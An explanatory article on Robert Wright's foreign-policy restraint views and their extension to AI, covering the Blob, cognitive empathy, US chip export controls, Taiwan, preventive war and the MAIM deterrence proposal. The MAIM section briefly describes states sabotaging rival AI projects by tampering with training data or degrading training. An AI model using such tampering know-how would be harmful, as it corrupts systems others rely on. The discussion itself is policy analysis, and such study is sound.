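# Robert Wright on foreign-policy restraint and artificial intelligence

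## Wright's foreign-policy outlook and his place among advocates of restraint

Robert Wright (born 1957) is an American journalist and author who has written about evolution, religion, world politics and, most recently, artificial intelligence. His books include *The Moral Animal* (1994), on evolutionary psychology, *Nonzero* (1999), on the direction of human history, and *The Evolution of God* (2009), a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site for filmed conversations between writers, years before podcasts caught on (Fortune, 2026). He now edits the NonZero Newsletter and hosts the podcast *Robert Wright's Nonzero*, which was called *The Wright Show* until 2022. His latest book, *The God Test*, came out in June 2026. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discussed its call for new forms of international governance to deal with AI.

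Wright had a settled view of foreign policy before he turned to AI. He thinks that the United States intervenes abroad too often and misreads its rivals, and that the resulting hostility keeps governments from dealing with shared dangers.

### Non-zero-sum games

The oldest part of this view comes from game theory, which distinguishes zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, from non-zero-sum games, where both players can gain or both can lose. Wright's standard example of a non-zero-sum game is an arms race. If both countries hold back, they save money and lower the chance of catastrophe, so each has a reason to accept limits if the other will.

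In *Nonzero* Wright applied this idea to all of human history. New technologies kept letting people gain from cooperating with more people over longer distances, and societies grew larger and more complex as they took up those gains, from hunter-gatherer villages to city-states and eventually nation-states. Wright thinks the same logic now favours some form of global organisation. In the Carnegie Endowment talk *A Cosmic History of Globalization* (2001), he argued that globalisation had been "in the cards" all along. *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review in Wilson Quarterly, found his case for a direction in history astonishingly effective. The psychologist Steven Pinker was less convinced. He expected cooperation to level off once the pleasure of having more than before no longer outweighed the pleasure of having more than one's neighbours.

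Pinker's objection bears on foreign policy because a government that cares mostly about its lead over a rival may turn down a deal that would benefit both. Wright does not assume that governments will accept such deals. In *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, a spring 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the world's political system was mostly unable to put solutions into practice, and that countries would first have to become less suspicious of each other and less divided at home. He had just launched a paid edition of his newsletter focused on this problem, which he called, only partly in jest, the "Apocalypse Aversion Project".

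### Restraint and progressive realism

Restraint is the view that the United States should use military force less, make fewer security commitments and rely more on diplomacy. It took its present shape in the debate over the Iraq War, which realists, libertarians and progressives opposed for different reasons. The rival position, deep engagement, is that the United States should remain the leading security power in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East through its alliances and forces stationed abroad. *Competing Visions of Restraint* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) counts anyone who wants substantially less American military engagement in at least one of those regions as a restrainer. This broad definition includes people who want to leave the Middle East to concentrate on China.

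Wright proposed his version, progressive realism, in a New York Times essay in 2006. He began from a standard realist principle, that American foreign policy exists to serve American interests, and argued that technology was changing what those interests required. That July, he restated the argument in *Progressive Realism, Take 2* (2006), after a Washington Monthly blogger complained that he had not followed Wright's reasoning about terrorism.

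The restatement is based on what Wright called the "growing lethality of hatred". He argued that as weapons improve and spread, the same amount of hatred of America will lead to more American deaths. In his view, the country should therefore avoid making enemies needlessly, by fighting no more wars like the one in Iraq, respecting international law, and trying to accommodate how other peoples see things. He thought this would not be enough in the long run, and that within half a century American security would require intrusive arms control covering every nation. Such control would work best, he added, if all nations were free-market democracies by then, because it is easier to see what happens inside open societies, for example in biotech facilities that could make weapons, and because trade gives them a stake in world order.

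He knew this last part sounded neoconservative. He answered that democracy had decades to spread, so there was no need to invade anyone, and that trade would help it spread because economic liberty strongly encourages political liberty. He therefore wanted to engage Iran and North Korea economically instead of isolating them.

The label "progressive realism" won some support. The political scientist Joseph Nye recommended it to the Democratic Party in *Progressive Realism*, published in The Bangkok Post. Michael Lind, another foreign-policy writer, criticized realism itself. He wrote on openDemocracy that most realists had been as contemptuous of liberal internationalism as of neoconservatism, and he took the need for an apologetic adjective like "progressive" as a sign that something was wrong with plain realism.

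### The Blob

Ben Rhodes, an aide and speechwriter to President Obama, coined "the Blob" as a rude name for the American foreign-policy establishment. Robert Wright tried to turn it into a usable category in an October 2021 essay for his newsletter, which Responsible Statecraft also ran as *Toward a unified theory of Blob-dom*. He was responding to Thomas Wright, a Brookings Institution scholar who had told the New York Times that people using the term were not thinking clearly. Thomas Wright said that opinion on Afghanistan varied widely even within Brookings, and that he himself had supported the withdrawal.

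Robert Wright replied that the Blob is the dominant part of the establishment, whose members disagree about plenty but share certain habits. To show that the category picks out something real, he chose four Obama policies which, he argued, most of the establishment supported and most restrainers opposed:

- In Libya, an air campaign to protect civilians in one city turned into an operation to overthrow the government. It left the country in lasting chaos and spread weapons across the Middle East and Africa.
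- In Syria, the United States and its partners armed one side of a civil war, which in Wright's account prolonged the war and put weapons in the hands of jihadists.
- In Ukraine, American officials backed a protest movement that ended with an elected president fleeing the country. Wright holds that Russia saw an American-backed ouster and responded by seizing Crimea and arming rebels in the east.
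- Obama sharply increased drone strikes, including in countries with which the United States was not at war.

Wright argued that neoconservatives and liberal internationalists mostly agreed on all four, so the familiar labels miss the division that "Blob" captures. This is a reasonable argument for having the word, but weaker evidence of how the establishment thinks in general, since Wright picked the cases and did not count who stood where. He admitted exceptions, including restrainers who accept frequent drone strikes as a substitute for deeper involvement. All four cases also concern intervention, so they reveal little about the alliances in Europe and Asia, which Thomas Wright most wants to keep.

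The essay also lists six traits. The first, threat inflation, means becoming more alarmed than the facts warrant, whether by a single large terrorist attack or by a rising China asserting itself in its region. Manichaeism is the habit of sorting countries into good guys and bad guys, and American exceptionalism puts the United States at the head of the good ones. Wright thinks these three together produce the fourth, meddling, because people who hold such beliefs feel entitled to interfere in other countries by force, sanctions or covert means. The fifth, naive do-goodism, is confidence that Americans have the skill to improve the places they interfere in. The last is hypocrisy about international law. Wright's examples are the 1999 Kosovo intervention, the Iraq War, the deployment of troops to Syria and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges. He considers all four fairly clear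 violations that drew no complaint from people who praise the "rules based order".

No single trait is required for membership. Wright borrowed this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noted that no one property is common to everything we call a game. The approach is reasonable for a definition, but people will find it hard to show that they don't belong.

### From democracies against autocracies to AI

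Wright considered even Rhodes partly a member of the Blob, because Rhodes wanted to put promoting democracy at the centre of American policy. Wright wrote that he loved liberal democracy and hated autocracy. But he objected to drawing a battle line between democracies and autocracies, as he thought President Biden's planned "summit of democracies" would begin to do. Such a line could block cooperation on climate change, pandemics, biological weapons and weapons in space.

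That list omits AI, but Wright had already raised it a few months earlier in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He named AI as one of several new arms races and worried about the United States and China each developing it amid intense suspicion of what the other was doing. By June 2023 he had made it the subject of an article, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, which described a cold war between the two AI superpowers as a recipe for apocalypse (Wright, 2023).

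In July 2024 Wright included AI in a restatement of his whole outlook. *Real Progressive Realism* (Wright, 2024) criticised "The Case for Progressive Realism", a Foreign Affairs essay by David Lammy, who was about to become Britain's foreign secretary. Wright thought Lammy's programme was much the same vision that had long guided the Labour Party and the Democrats, and in critical respects close to neoconservatism, though less harmful than some other versions of "Blobthink". He saw two dangers in continuing with it: the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East might spread, and, more slowly, a divided world would fail to deal with its common problems. Among these he listed climate change, conflict in space, engineered pandemics and the ungoverned development of AI, which he called especially daunting in a cold war.

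Wright had formed his diagnosis of American policy before he looked closely at AI, and he later added AI to that argument. He therefore did not invent a foreign policy to suit his fears about AI, but he has to show separately that AI fits the pattern of climate change or space weapons.

### Cognitive empathy

Wright attributes much of this failure to psychology. He uses "cognitive empathy" to mean understanding how another party sees a situation. In *The Radical Power of Cognitive Empathy*, Wright (2022) distinguished it from emotional empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings. Cognitive empathy requires no sympathy or goodwill, and he recommends it particularly for dealing with enemies because it helps predict what they will do.

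His main historical case is the First World War. One country prepares its army for defence. A neighbour mistakes this for a plan to attack and prepares its own army, which the first country misreads in the same way, and the cycle continues until one side decides it would be safer to strike first. Wright traces such misreadings to attribution error, the tendency to blame a friend's bad behaviour on circumstances and an enemy's on character. People also credit a friend's good behaviour to character and an enemy's to circumstances, so an enemy has almost no way to improve its reputation.

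*The Kay Burley Path to World Peace* (Wright, 2024) reproduces an exchange from an April 2024 television interview as a small modern example. David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had condemned Iran's attack on Israel as reckless. The journalist Kay Burley asked him what Britain would do if a hostile nation flattened one of its consulates. Cameron said it would take very strong action.

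On Wright's account, cognitive empathy can give reason for alarm as easily as for calm, which helps answer the worry that understanding an aggressor leads to excusing him. When a reader asked how cognitive empathy would have helped Neville Chamberlain with Hitler, Wright (2022) answered in *Understanding a Putin or a Hitler* that Chamberlain had failed at it, because he misjudged how far Hitler's territorial ambitions went.

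It can also go wrong, as one of Wright's own examples suggests. In the 2021 interview he discussed Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border. He did not applaud the build-up, but he pointed to an earlier Ukrainian one and suggested that Russia had been sending a warning and was not planning to attack. The troops did pull back that spring, but in February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Wright may have read the 2021 episode correctly, and the later one may have been different, but a government that had taken lasting reassurance from his reading would have been badly unprepared. Wiblin raised a more practical doubt, noting that people have been urging these virtues on each other since written records began. Wright granted that it was a "heavy lift" but said the stakes justified trying even with a small chance of success.

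### Ties to restraint organisations

Wright has fairly loose links to the organised restraint movement. His Blob essay was republished with permission in Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 2019 to promote diplomacy and military restraint. In that essay Wright used "Quincy coalition" as one name for restrainers in general. Rajan Menon and Andrew Bacevich, in The National Interest's *U.S. Foreign Policy Restraint*, attributed the phrase to John Ikenberry and Daniel Deudney, two liberal internationalists who had attacked the movement in 2021.

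Wright also has informal ties to the Quincy Institute, Defense Priorities and the Cato Institute. He and Quincy have both worked with Connor Echols, whom Wright (2021), in *TWIB*, introduced as his newsletter's associate editor. The Quincy Institute's *Connor Echols* page lists that job as a past one and Echols as managing editor of Responsible Statecraft. The staff list in the NonZero Newsletter's *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse* has him as managing editor of NonZero, having come from Quincy, so he evidently moved from the newsletter to Quincy and back. Defense Priorities, another group that promotes restraint, has a profile of Wright under "People", but it mentions only his newsletter and *Nonzero*, and no role in the organisation. In 2022, Wright was a guest on a podcast of the libertarian Cato Institute to discuss how American policy had made war in Ukraine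 more likely.

He also disagrees with much of the movement about what should replace American military dominance. Priebe and colleagues, who interviewed sixteen restrainers, sort them into three camps. Realists think American power provokes other states into arming and forming alliances against the United States. Conservatives fear that a permanent war footing harms life at home, and many distrust international institutions for moving decisions even further from voters. Progressives object that Washington relies on the military when its most urgent problems, such as climate change and inequality, have no military solution.

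Wright belongs with the progressives. In the Blob essay, he called restrainers on the left "progressive realists." They want the United States to take a lead in building strong international governance. Restrainers on the right, he wrote, tend to support economic engagement but only parts of that governance, such as arms control. Realists generally doubt that international institutions can do much to restrain powerful states. Wright is slightly unusual among progressives. Priebe and colleagues found that progressive restrainers count powerful authoritarian states among the main threats to American interests, but Wright spends far more effort warning against the campaign to oppose such states.

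### The case against

Quillette's *Empathy for the Devil* attacked Wright's foreign-policy outlook in July 2024. It argued that realists treat states as interchangeable objects that respond to the distribution of power, and so miss ideology, institutions, history and the personalities of leaders. Unlike them, Wright trusts international institutions, but the article claimed that he wants those institutions to include authoritarian governments while treating even the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as none of America's business.

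Part of this criticism is mistaken. Wright (2022) wrote at length about Vladimir Putin's thinking in *Putin's global crusade against domestic political threats*, so he hardly treats leaders as billiard balls. On human rights, Wright replied in the Blob essay that American efforts to protect them everywhere have done more harm than good, including to the people they were meant to help. One can dispute this claim about results without accusing him of indifference.

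The charge about regime type is harder to dismiss, and Wright's own argument from 2006 supports it. If democracies make better arms-control partners because outsiders can see into them, then the agreements he now wants with closed states are harder to verify. He had counted on trade to open those states up, but China traded heavily with the West for decades and remains a one-party state.

In *The Folly of Retrenchment* (2020), Thomas Wright made the broader case against pulling back. He argued that if American forces left Europe and Asia, regional rivals would compete harder, some abandoned allies would seek nuclear weapons, and nationalist parties in Europe would gain. China and Russia would dominate their neighbours within spheres of influence whose borders nobody could settle. He also argued that the public would not support pulling back, since almost three-quarters of Americans in a 2019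 survey thought alliances made the country safer.

Restrainers have answers to some of this, though not always the same ones. In December 2019, Stephen Walt had already rejected the label "isolationist" in Responsible Statecraft's *A Manifesto For Restrainers*. He wanted continued trade and diplomacy, and argued that rich allies would pay for their own defence only once they stopped relying on the United States. Some realists would accept allies having their own nuclear weapons, which few progressives would welcome. Walt also cited polls showing falling support for foreign adventures. Both men can be right about public opinion, since people can like alliances and dislike wars.

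Much of Thomas Wright's case is against people who would dissolve alliances, which the Blob essay does not propose. But his argument about China does apply to Robert Wright. He argues that the United States and China threaten each other because of their political systems as well as their actions. For example, a free press that exposes corruption in Beijing endangers the Chinese government whether or not anyone in Washington intends it. If he is right, better diplomacy and more careful perspective-taking can reduce the hostility only so far.

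Other advocates of restraint may agree with Robert Wright about Libya, Syria and Iraq but still want to contain China. Stephen Walt wanted most American military effort to go into keeping China from dominating Asia, and John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realist critics of American intervention, has concluded that the United States should balance aggressively against China now.

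## Why Wright thinks chip controls and an AI race make war more likely

Wright disagrees with restrainers like Walt and Mearsheimer about China, and much of his criticism of US policy toward China concerns computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to build advanced AI. Wright calls this policy the "chip war" and thinks it has made a war over Taiwan more likely. He thinks the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, adds to the danger by giving whichever country is behind a reason to strike first.

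### The chip controls

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The first Trump administration cut off individual Chinese firms such as Huawei. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Wright (2024) wrote in *Has Biden's Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?* that the goal was to slow China's progress in AI.

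The rules have loosened and tightened several times since. Biden let Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, the H20. In January 2025 his officials issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and mostly repealed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not its best. If sellers met extra security conditions, the department would now consider their applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

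By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. These figures come from a congressional report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter but then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

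Chinese firms had also been renting American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

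### The Taiwan argument

Wright gave his fullest account of the danger in November 2024, in a conversation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz for the Cognitive Revolution episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Before the controls, he argued, TSMC's factories supplied advanced chips to both China and the West, and a war would almost certainly have put those factories out of action. If the United States lost, it would probably bomb them as it withdrew. If the factories survived, the Dutch company ASML could stop servicing their machines. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML is the only maker of the lithography systems that the most advanced chips require.

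Neither side could therefore capture the factories in working order, and both would lose their supply of chips. Wright compares this to mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. The controls then took most of the advanced chips away from China and left them with the United States and its allies, so China now has less to lose from a war.

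Others had noticed the first half of this argument. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, traces it to the idea of a "silicon shield", which held that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips as it had defended Kuwait for its oil. By 2021 China depended on those chips too. Hsu (2022) wrote soon after the controls began that this dependence had helped protect Taiwan. Wright credits the second half, that the controls weaken this protection, to Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge. Wright complains that he has hardly heard the point in the foreign-policy establishment.

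Wright imagines Chinese leaders who already want Taiwan for older reasons and who reconsider the downsides of invading every year. He is not claiming here that they would invade to seize or destroy the chip factories. American arms shipments to the island make waiting less attractive. Defense Priorities also warns that American efforts to deter an invasion could persuade Beijing that it is running out of time to invade. The chip controls also push China to make more of its own chips, and Wright thinks that after a war China might have a better supply of mid-range chips than the West.

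The strength of this argument depends on what China expects to lose in a war besides access to advanced chips. The numbers in this example are invented and are not Wright's. Suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 90 and expect losses of 100 from a war, including 15 from losing advanced chips. War would leave them 10 worse off, so they don't invade. If the controls have already ended their access to those chips, the expected losses fall to 85, and war leaves them 5 better off. But if the other expected losses, such as those from sanctions and possible defeat, are 150 instead of 85, the controls only change the result from −75 to −60, and China still has good reason not to invade.

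The argument therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Wright told Labenz that "you can't argue with the game theory here", which is too strong if it means the danger must be large. Later in the same conversation, he granted that China would face heavy sanctions when its economy was already in trouble, and that it had many other geopolitical reasons to hesitate. Those concessions seem to fit the second set of numbers better than the first.

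China also still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips. When Labenz raised this, Wright answered that many of them are low-performance chips, but Chinese factories need those too. Taiwan has 31 percent of the world's capacity for the older processors used in cars and household goods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The controls have also varied in strictness. By Wright's reasoning, the H200 sales restored some of China's interest in keeping TSMC running, and the November rule on rented chips then reduced it.

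Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, doubts that economic ties do much to prevent war. He told UnHerd that leaders have often judged a war worth its economic costs, or underestimated those costs, and gave Vladimir Putin as an example. If Miller is right, China's need for Taiwanese chips never did much to prevent a war, and the controls removed little protection. His examples don't show that costs never deter leaders, since wars that leaders decided against are harder to count, but they are a good reason to keep the 15 in the calculation small.

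### A reason to strike first

Wright also thinks that China, instead of regretting the loss of the factories, could come to want them destroyed. This argument depends on a theory, common among AI researchers, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would soon improve itself into superintelligence. AGI means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. A country only months ahead could then dominate everyone else.

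If both governments believe this, the one behind may think it must act now or submit later. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a newsletter post from March 2025, Wright argued that if the United States seemed clearly closer to AGI, disabling TSMC's factories could become a Chinese goal "in and of itself". *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) raises a similar possibility, that by taking Taiwan, China could erase America's best hope of keeping its AI edge.

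Fear of losing the race matters more than the lost deterrent because it can add far more to the value of attacking. In the second case above, war still left China 60 worse off after the controls, so the loss of chips alone did not make attacking worthwhile. If stopping a rival from dominating the world is worth another 70, war leaves China 10 better off.

It also requires Chinese leaders to believe that a small lead would be decisive, that they are losing, and that an attack would change the outcome. An attack might not do so, because destroying TSMC would not remove the chips already running in American data centres. It would help China more early in the race, when it is also harder to know who will win.

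Labenz passed on a question from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who asked why TSMC was still there if the Chinese government shared the expectations of Western AI leaders. Mowshowitz answered that Beijing did not yet believe them at a gut level. Wright agreed that Beijing was probably only beginning to take the idea seriously, and he worried about what it would learn from essays like those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who supports the chip controls. China has still not attacked four years after the controls began, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation and the view that war would do China more harm than good equally well.

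Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also list preventive war among the main dangers of a race. They think it is most plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Democracies can be tempted to attack first too. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it.

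### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The nuclear example comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They take the risk of pre-emption as seriously as Wright does but think it could help keep the peace.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a country making an all-out bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction.

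The sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly tamper with the training data or degrade the training itself, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a country could not protect itself well enough to ignore these threats. Building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still attack it.

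"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, though keeping it stable will take work. It recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

Wright interviewed Hendrycks when the paper came out, and afterwards wrote that he did not find MAIM a very plausible source of stability even with these improvements. Under nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is a nuclear attack, which everybody can recognise. Wright thinks the rules of MAIM are fuzzier and each side's actions easier to misread. Nobody has agreed, for instance, on how large or capable a training run must be before it counts as a bid for dominance.

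Sabotage is also hard to identify, because AI training often goes wrong unpredictably. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives saboteurs cover and limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault may mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

Wright's own example of a misread threat is the chip controls, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all support. He suspects that China finds the controls more threatening than American officials realise. MAIM can work only if each government knows when it is frightening the other, and Wright thinks Washington is bad at this kind of cognitive empathy. This is his best objection, because China could reasonably see export controls as part of the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter, even though Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss them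 mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states.

At least one serious dispute of this kind has already happened. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (the "50% rule"), China tightened its controls on important minerals, and President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. Wright (2025) discussed the episode with Triolo in *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown*, which presents the 50% rule as the real escalation. Because the dispute was over trade, both governments could still back down. They would have much less room to correct a mistake if one of them fired a missile at a data centre.

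Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have further doubts about MAIM. If companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies, deterrence will depend on the threat of missile strikes, and one side may fire at a data centre because it wrongly believes the other is training its most advanced system there. MAIM also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because a race without it could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they couldn't determine which risk was greater. Deterrence might also slow AI development, giving researchers more time to make it safe.

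Wright and Hendrycks are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that MAIM can bring stability without lengthy treaty negotiations, but the formal understandings they also recommend, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, would have to be negotiated. Wright wants the two governments to start talking in any case, and he doubts that fear of sabotage will keep them safe until they do.

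### The case for the controls, and their record

Supporters of the controls think advanced chips are too useful to sell to a rival. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the November 2026 rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" and that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

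The military argument applies directly to Taiwan. Hsu reported in 2022 that the Biden administration was worried about China using TSMC chips in hypersonic missiles. The chips that give China a reason to avoid war could therefore also help it win one. In the first calculation, China gains 90 from war and loses 100. If the controls weaken its forces enough to cut the expected gain to 70, and also remove the 15 in lost chips, the result goes from −10 to −15, and war becomes less attractive. Whether the controls make war more or less likely therefore depends on how much they weaken China's military, and Wright has not shown that this effect is small.

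How much the chip controls have held China back is disputed. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, compares them with CoCom, through which the United States and its allies denied advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. In 1978 the Pentagon official who had directed the American controls estimated that they had contributed to a lead of about two to five years in electronics. But the Soviet Union fell behind largely because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, a problem Chinese firms do not have. The study also found that controls tend to spread well beyond the few technologies they begin with. Adding five countries to the licensing rules in November 2026 fits that pattern.

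Triolo thinks the controls have partly worked, but have also given China's chip industry a strong push. Before October 2022, he said in comments Wright reported, Chinese chipmakers could buy the best American, Japanese and Dutch tools and had little reason to buy Chinese ones. Since then hundreds of Chinese companies have begun working together more closely, with Huawei coordinating them. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made chip. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, replied that there were doubts about whether China could make the phone chips in large numbers. By August 2024 Huawei was preparing an AI chip that it said rivalled Nvidia's H100.

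The licensing figures from 2026 suggest that China still has too few chips. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have asked to sell Chinese-linked companies more than 3.4 million chips, none of them the most advanced, if Huawei could already meet the demand. So the controls seem to have left China short of good chips for now while encouraging it to become self-sufficient, which would also leave it with less to lose if TSMC's factories were destroyed.

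The controls have hurt Chinese AI models less than Chinese chipmaking. In late 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model only about nine weeks after o1 appeared, though Labenz thought it was not as good. DeepSeek's R1 model shook the American stock market in January 2025, and Wright (2025) wrote in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that it highlighted "a fundamental flaw" in the policy. R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models despite the controls, but not how much further DeepSeek would have got with more chips. It is also poor evidence of what strict controls would achieve, because Chinese firms have had licensed, rented and smuggled American chips.

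If Wright is even partly right about Taiwan, the controls add some risk of war whether or not they work. If they do little to slow Chinese AI, the United States is accepting that risk for a small gain. If the November rule works and the American lead grows, China's leaders will have more reason to fear losing the race, and so more reason to consider attacking before they lose.

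## Wright's dispute with AI leaders who want to beat China

Some of the people building AI support the chip controls, and several of their companies also supply the American military. In November 2024 Meta offered the US government its Llama models for national security work. In *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) linked this decision to the company's campaign for open-source AI. Anthropic opened its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies at about the same time. Both companies went through established contractors. Meta's partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

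Wright responded that month with an essay called *AI surrenders to the military-industrial complex*. He wrote that Anthropic's decision should have surprised nobody, despite the company's reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan for democracies to use AI to gain military superiority over their rivals.

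### The plan to stay ahead

Amodei set out this plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good AI could do in fields such as medicine. He worried that AI would also help autocrats, because it improves surveillance and propaganda. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a lead by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to "achieve robust military superiority" and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The remaining adversaries would become more and more isolated, until they had good reason to accept the same offer and "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

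Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gave more attention to the dangers. He asked for a sober discussion of AI risk, free of what he called "doomerism". He worried about China in particular because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He also wanted democracies to accept limits on their own use of AI, including a ban on mass surveillance of their citizens.

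Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and that a lead of a year or two could decide a war. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take over the work eventually. He also thought a clear lead would make AI development safer, because the leading country could stop to fix a dangerous system, which neither country could risk doing if they were level.

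Labenz described much the same reasoning at Anthropic when he interviewed Wright again for The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* (2026). By his account, people there expect to need powerful AI's help to control very powerful AI, and they want to reach that stage with time to spare. They think the lead might give them three to six months, in 2028 or 2029. Labenz said he didn't like those odds.

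Wright answered that a race gives the losing side a reason to attack, and that if the transition is so delicate, people should want more time before it as well as during it. He conceded that his own alternative, a rapprochement with China, would also be hard to get right. Anthropic had recently acknowledged that AI might soon be improving itself and had proposed studying what a slowdown would take. Wright was exasperated that a company which had predicted this for years was only now starting to study a slowdown. Labenz told him that people had worked on the question for years, though he was unsure how much they had achieved.

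In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, Wright called Amodei's view of the race a "suicidal ideology" but also called him more sincere than most of his peers. Wright believes that others in Silicon Valley talk about China mainly because it helps them avoid regulation. Amodei, by contrast, had co-written a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a well-known China hawk, and Wright thinks he means what he writes.

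### What China wants

Racing makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. People usually think it would be because they expect China to impose its system of government on everyone else. Wright told Labenz that there was no evidence for this. He made a more careful claim, which is easier to defend, in his *Scaling Laws* conversation with Alan Rozenshtein. There he said only that it was very unclear to him whether China had this goal, and that he knew of some evidence people cite for it.

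Wright suspects that Americans are partly projecting. The United States has invaded or sanctioned countries to push them toward its own form of government, so Americans expect a powerful China to do the same. This might explain why people in Washington so rarely question the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

Xi Jinping's statements fit either reading. In October 2017 he told the Communist Party congress that China's path offered other developing countries a new option. That December he told a gathering of foreign political parties that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it.

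Among scholars, Jessica Chen Weiss is fairly close to Wright. In *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), she argued that Beijing mainly wants to secure its own rule. Its policies help other autocrats, but she did not see a campaign to spread autocracy. A study by Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2024) is more useful to hawks. They showed Chinese state media to people in 19 countries, and many viewers came to prefer China's model to America's. China evidently cares whether foreigners admire its system, but that is very different from imposing the system by force.

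Trade in surveillance equipment is more worrying. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, and more so in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Perhaps Chinese companies were just meeting demand to make money, but China can strengthen authoritarian rule abroad without planning to.

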